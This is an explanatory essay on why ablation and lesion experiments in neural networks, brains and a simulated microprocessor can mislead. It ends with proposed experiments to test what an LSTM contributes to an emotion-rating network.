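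Another part of the gap between a head's direct effect and the drop from removing it comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what the head adds. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by 0.3. The drop is arguably the right measure of the head's contribution here, because it captures the head's net effect on the logit, but the direct effect of 1.0 better describes what the head itself was doing.

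Self-repair, like redundancy, makes a small drop hard to interpret. It is a less likely explanation for the converted language models that performed just as well without their linear attention. In those models the linear path alone scored at chance, so there is little evidence that it had been doing work that other parts could take over.

### Values the network never met in training

A lesion can also lower performance for reasons unrelated to the component's function. It may put the network into a state that no real input could produce, and the network isn't trained to handle such states. Li and Janson's comparison of replacement values showed how large this effect can be.

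Rushing and Nanda found that the choice of replacement also affects rescaling. They lesioned one head in a small model and looked at the words where it contributed most. The running total shrank on 91% of those words when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, on 99% when they used its mean output, and on all of them when they used zero. They recommend avoiding zero, or keeping the scaling factor at its original value during the lesion.

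The measured drop is the component's contribution, minus whatever the rest of the network makes up for, plus any damage the removal does elsewhere. A drop of 0.2 could come from a component that contributed 0.5, of which 0.3 was restored, or from one that contributed 0.1 and whose removal did another 0.1 of damage elsewhere.

### How the wiring changes the drop

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, showed early on that the same lesion can destroy performance in one architecture and leave it unharmed in another. They trained two networks to sort small images into ten classes, then deleted parts of each network one at a time. One was a 15-layer VGG-type network, in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. The other was a residual network with 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks.

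Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting a block of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference unless it was one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution.

A residual block adds something to its input and passes on the sum:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

If the researcher deletes $f_i$, the next block still receives $y_{i-1}$. Writing out two blocks gives

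$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

so a signal can pass through both blocks, either one, or neither. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ routes, and deleting one block leaves half of them. The VGG network has a single route through its layers, and any deletion breaks it.

Veit and colleagues also deleted larger numbers of blocks at random, and the error rose gradually. With ten blocks gone, the network still classified about 80% of the images correctly, although only one in 1,024 of its routes remained. (They report one in a million, but $2^{44}$ is about a thousandth of $2^{54}$.) They concluded that the network behaves like a large collection of shallower networks that depend little on one another.

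*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) explains the same lesions differently. It proposes that an early layer makes a rough estimate and the next few layers refine it, so deleting one of these later layers leaves a slightly rougher estimate. Rushing and Nanda consider a similar idea as an explanation for self-repair. A small drop is consistent with both explanations, so we cannot tell them apart by deleting single layers.

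In the emotion network, the size of a performance drop would also depend on the wiring. The transformer blocks in the Simple Fusion Transformer (SFT) have residual connections, so information could still get past a block deleted at test time. The LSTM has no such bypass, because everything the encoder produces has to pass through it to reach the ratings. A larger drop from deleting the LSTM would therefore partly reflect its position in the network.

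### Deleting one direction does not delete the information

Some lesions target a piece of information instead of a component. Researchers first train a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a variable from the network's internal values. A probe might be able to tell from the LSTM's memory whether the speaker has mentioned a death, for example. That would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A common next step is to delete the direction the probe reads and see whether the network's performance falls. If $h$ holds the internal values and $w$ is the probe's direction, with length 1, the lesion is

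$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this lesion does not remove the information. Suppose, for example, that a layer stores a variable $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. The lesion leaves $h' = (0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second copy. Performance collapses if the rest of the network also reads the first copy, but does not change if it reads the second. Since $y$ is still present in both cases, neither result shows whether the network could perform the task without it.

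Jiang tested this on small transformers and recurrent networks. As they read a sequence, the networks had to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (parity), how deeply a set of brackets was nested, or the combined result of a series of rearrangements, depending on the task. New probes trained after the lesion did as well as the old ones. On parity, for example, a probe's accuracy in a Mamba network was .987 before the lesion and .988 after.

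Deleting one direction reduced the transformer's performance on brackets by nearly a third, while no network lost more than 4.9% on parity or rearrangements. The information survived the deletion in every case, so these results do not support the usual reading that the transformer needs the information about brackets and the networks barely need the information about parity.

A better test is to delete the direction, train a new probe, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe can beat chance. This test reversed the conclusion for parity and rearrangements. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%.

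In many cases Jiang stopped this test after deleting 100 of the layer's 128 directions, with the probe still above chance. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions removed 59% of the transformer's accuracy above chance, so a comparison of targeted and random lesions has to use fewer directions. With 32, the targeted lesion removed 83% and the random one 4%. Information may also survive in a form that no linear probe can read. In one run on parity, the probe fell to chance but the network still solved the task.

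### Silencing a songbird's brain region

If the performance drop is accurate and the network does depend on the component, then the component has what *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls causal relevance. The paper distinguishes this from the component's causal role, which is the operation it performs.

A male zebra finch sings a courtship song he learned when young. A brain region called HVC controls the song's timing and receives input from a smaller region called Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif in five birds by injecting a drug. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were disrupted and resembled the babbling of young birds. This looks like strong evidence that Nif helps produce the song.

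In five other birds the researchers destroyed Nif permanently. When these birds started singing again two days later, their songs were much as before.

Recordings from HVC explained the difference. Right after a Nif lesion, HVC activity fell sharply and its pattern during song changed. Both recovered over the next few days, along with the song. Much of the pattern came back overnight, when the birds were not practising. HVC had evidently needed a certain level of input to work properly, but Nif had not been supplying the song itself. Otchy and colleagues call such a role permissive, in contrast to an instructive role, where a region supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs.

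In rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, silencing the motor cortex ruined the timing, but rats with permanent lesions there could still do the task. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques in animals, describes a similar case in primates, where permanent damage to either of two areas that can trigger eye movements causes only a temporary deficit.

Like the drug, a test-time lesion shows what happens when the input to later layers suddenly changes. A network with fixed weights cannot adjust the way the finches did over two days. The nearest equivalent to those two days is a short period of further training. Meyes and colleagues repeatedly removed a quarter of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, a large image-recognition network, and retrained it after each removal. Most of the lost accuracy returned within one episode of training, even with up to 80% of the layer's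 filters gone.

Retraining on labelled images lets a network relearn the lost function, whereas the finches recovered without practice. Adjusting only the scale and offset of the later layers' inputs would be closer to the birds' recovery. If that restores most of the score, the component's role was probably permissive.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried lesions on a system that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated the processor transistor by transistor and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They then disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start.

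Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add binary digits, and some games needed a particular circuit when others did not. By the usual reasoning from lesions, one would wrongly conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong if disabling it stops only that game.

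This experiment has none of the problems described earlier. The simulation is exact, each lesion removes one transistor, and the effect on the game is real. The mistake is to describe the transistor's function in terms of the task the researchers chose. Wu and colleagues tested only one task, so their results can't show whether the transformer encodes what they call "emotional information" or does something more general that any task with long transcripts would need.

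Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Afendulev and colleagues did something similar with hybrid language models, using one task that required only recall and another that required only answering in a given language.

### Double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have traditionally looked for double dissociations. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* defines a double dissociation as a case where one lesion impairs one function and spares another, while a second lesion does the reverse. In the standard example, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech.

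A single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task but not another, is much weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than a double dissociation. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a damaged knee that prevents running but not walking. Both use the knee, but running demands more of it. If another injury prevented walking but not running, this difference in demand could not explain both results, and separate mechanisms would seem more likely.

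*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed that even a double dissociation can be misleading. Some patients with brain damage read concrete words better than abstract ones, and others show the opposite pattern, which suggests that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately. Plaut damaged a neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separate part for either kind of word. Damage to the connections from the spelling units still mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the connections that refine the meaning mainly impaired concrete words.

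*Commentary on Thomas* explains how this happens. Both kinds of word used the same connections, but concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so they made better use of the recurrent connections among the meaning units and depended less on the connections from the spelling.

Random damage to either set of connections could also produce either impairment. A researcher who examined only one damaged network, as neuropsychologists often examine one patient, could have drawn the wrong conclusion about both sets.

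Plaut's network had several layers and pathways, which someone might regard as modules. Malharin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a simpler network, which had only spelling units, meaning units and two sets of connections. They trained it ten times, made ten copies of each trained network, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the other set, the recurrent connections, impaired performance only on concrete words, so the network had developed a partial division of labour.

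Afendulev and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-4B also show a double dissociation, between exact recall and the language of the answer. The model's attention cache and recurrent state are separate by design, so this is good evidence about where it stores each kind of information. It is weaker evidence that attention and recurrence specialise this way in general, because the pattern for style did not hold in every model.

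### Lesions that test a stated hypothesis

Lesions can still be useful, as these examples count mainly against removing a part, seeing what fails, and naming the part after the failure. Hu and colleagues recommend starting with a hypothesis about what operation the component performs, then predicting what a lesion should do if the hypothesis is right. The prediction should specify where and when the effect will appear, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay the same.

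In one experiment, mice had to remember a planned movement for a short time. Activity in a region of the motor cortex found in both halves of the brain predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold duplicate copies, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly returned to the right pattern, whereas after they silenced both, it did not return before the end of the delay. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The researchers could draw this conclusion because each possibility would have led to a different result.

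*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives this approach a mathematical form. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. An interchange intervention then sets a part to the value it would have had on a different input. The researcher makes the same change in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs still agree.

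Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a certain layer holds either the first number or the sum of the first two. Zeroing the layer would make the answers wrong in both cases, so a researcher could not tell from accuracy alone which one it holds. The researcher could find out with an interchange intervention, giving the network 1, 2 and 3 but replacing the layer's output with its output for 4, 5 and 6. The network would then answer 9 if the layer holds the first number, or 12 if it holds the sum of the first two.

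| What the layer holds | Value copied in | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | 4 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |

The share of such swaps in which the algorithm and the network agree measures how well the algorithm describes the network. A high share rules out only rival algorithms that predict different answers, so the researcher still has to think of the rivals.

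The method also avoids some of the problems with ordinary lesions. The copied value is one that the layer produces itself, which limits the damage from unfamiliar values. The hypothesis also predicts a particular new answer, which general disruption is unlikely to produce.

### What a retrained lesion can show

Retrained lesions avoid the problems of self-repair and unfamiliar values, but they show only whether a component helps a network learn the task. They provide no direct evidence about how the full model works.

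If the score doesn't fall, the network trained without the component may have learned a different solution. One network might track the events of a story while the other responds to emotional words, and both could score .34. To tell whether their solutions differ, the researcher would have to compare their predictions clip by clip or examine the networks themselves.

When removing a component lowers the score, the component may have helped only during training. Skip connections in residual networks probably get much of their value this way. Training adjusts each layer using a gradient, a signal that passes backwards from the output. Veit and colleagues found that this signal becomes much weaker with every block it passes through, and that in their 110-layer network most of it came through routes only 10 to 34 layers deep. A deep network without skip connections lacks these short routes and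 may learn badly as a result, so a drop in its score would not show that skip connections perform a special operation in recognising images.

Removing a component and retraining the network also can't show that the component is essential to a task in general. Wu and colleagues found that their design failed without an LSTM when trained on 114 clips. General-purpose language models built on transformers have since matched human accuracy at judging emotion from transcripts of similar stories. Those models learned from far more text and didn't have to rate emotion every second, but their success makes it unlikely that understanding emotion in a story requires an LSTM.

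### A follow-up for the LSTM

With words as the only input, the SFT scored .34 and B2-Trans, its variant without an LSTM, scored .03. Wu and colleagues' explanation of this gap is too general to test, because attention also moves information between windows. A testable version is that the LSTM keeps a summary of what the speaker has said so far and uses it to rate the current second.

The drop has at least three competing explanations. The LSTM may mainly supply information about order, if the encoder has no positional encoding. It may mainly smooth the ratings. Or it may make the network easier to train, in which case B2-Trans failed because it never learned the task properly.

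Smoothing could have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose that each window gives an estimate of the true rating plus random noise that is unrelated to the rating and averages zero. If the ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$ and the noise has one of $\sigma_e$, then

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\sigma_r^2}{2\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With $\sigma_r = 0.3$ and $\sigma_e = 0.9$, the CCC is .18. Averaging nine windows with independent noise divides the noise variance by nine, which raises the CCC to .67 if the rating hardly changes over those windows. A running average carries information from one window to the next, but it keeps no summary of the story and works the same way whatever the speaker says.

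Four new networks, each trained from scratch, could help to separate the explanations.

The first is B2-Trans with positional encoding. If the LSTM mainly supplied order, this network should do almost as well as the SFT.

The second is B2-Trans with a running average over its ratings. The average should include only the current and earlier seconds, since the LSTM can't use later ones. It should also be applied during training, because a network can make more extreme predictions when their noise will be averaged out. The average has to cover a long period, because each word vector covers five seconds and a nine-second average would include only two or three different word windows.

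For the third, the researcher keeps the LSTM but shuffles the earlier seconds. For example, to rate second 90, the LSTM receives the encoder's output for seconds 1 to 89 in random order, followed by second 90. This preserves the content of the story so far but removes its order. Each second needs its own pass through the LSTM, so a 135-second clip takes about 9,200 steps instead of 135, which is feasible for a network this small.

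The fourth is an SFT whose LSTM resets at every window, so it keeps its gates but carries nothing forward.

| New network | Summary of the story | Order | Smoothing | Easier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2-Trans with positional encoding | low | high | may rise | low |
| B2-Trans with a running average | low | low | high | low |
| SFT with a shuffled past | high | low | low | high |
| SFT with a resetting LSTM | low | low | low | high |

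"High" means close to .34 and "low" means close to .03. The entry for positional encoding and smoothing is uncertain because attention with access to positions could learn to average neighbouring windows itself. Testing the second network would then show whether averaging alone is enough.

The last column assumes that the LSTM's gates and bounded outputs make training easier. If its memory makes training easier instead, the resetting LSTM would fail too. The researcher could check this by copying the SFT's trained encoder into B2-Trans and continuing training from there. A score near .34 would mean that the network needs the LSTM to find a good solution but not to apply that solution.

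The results may well fall between high and low, since the LSTM could do several of these things at once. A useful measure is the share of the gap that each new network closes:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{new}} - .03}{.34 - .03}$$

A score of .25 would close 71% of the gap between .03 and .34. The comparison between the SFT and B1-LSTM on these clips had a standard error of about .06, so the test set could easily distinguish .03 from .34, but not .25 from .34. The researcher would also need to train each network several times, including the SFT and B2-Trans.

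An interchange intervention on the original SFT would test the claim more directly and require no training. The researcher runs the network on a story about winning a prize and saves the LSTM's memory and output at second 60. The researcher then runs the network on a story about a funeral and inserts the saved values at second 60, leaving the rest of the network and all the later words unchanged.

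If the LSTM keeps a summary of the story, the ratings after second 60 should become more positive and stay that way for some time. If it only smooths, the change should disappear within a few windows. Nothing should change if it only keeps track of position, because both states come from second 60, or if it helped only during training.

As a control, the researcher can insert a state from another sad story at the same second. This disturbs the network in a similar way but should barely change the ratings. Comparing the two kinds of swap over many pairs of stories would show how strongly, and for how many seconds, the earlier part of a story affects the later ratings through the LSTM.
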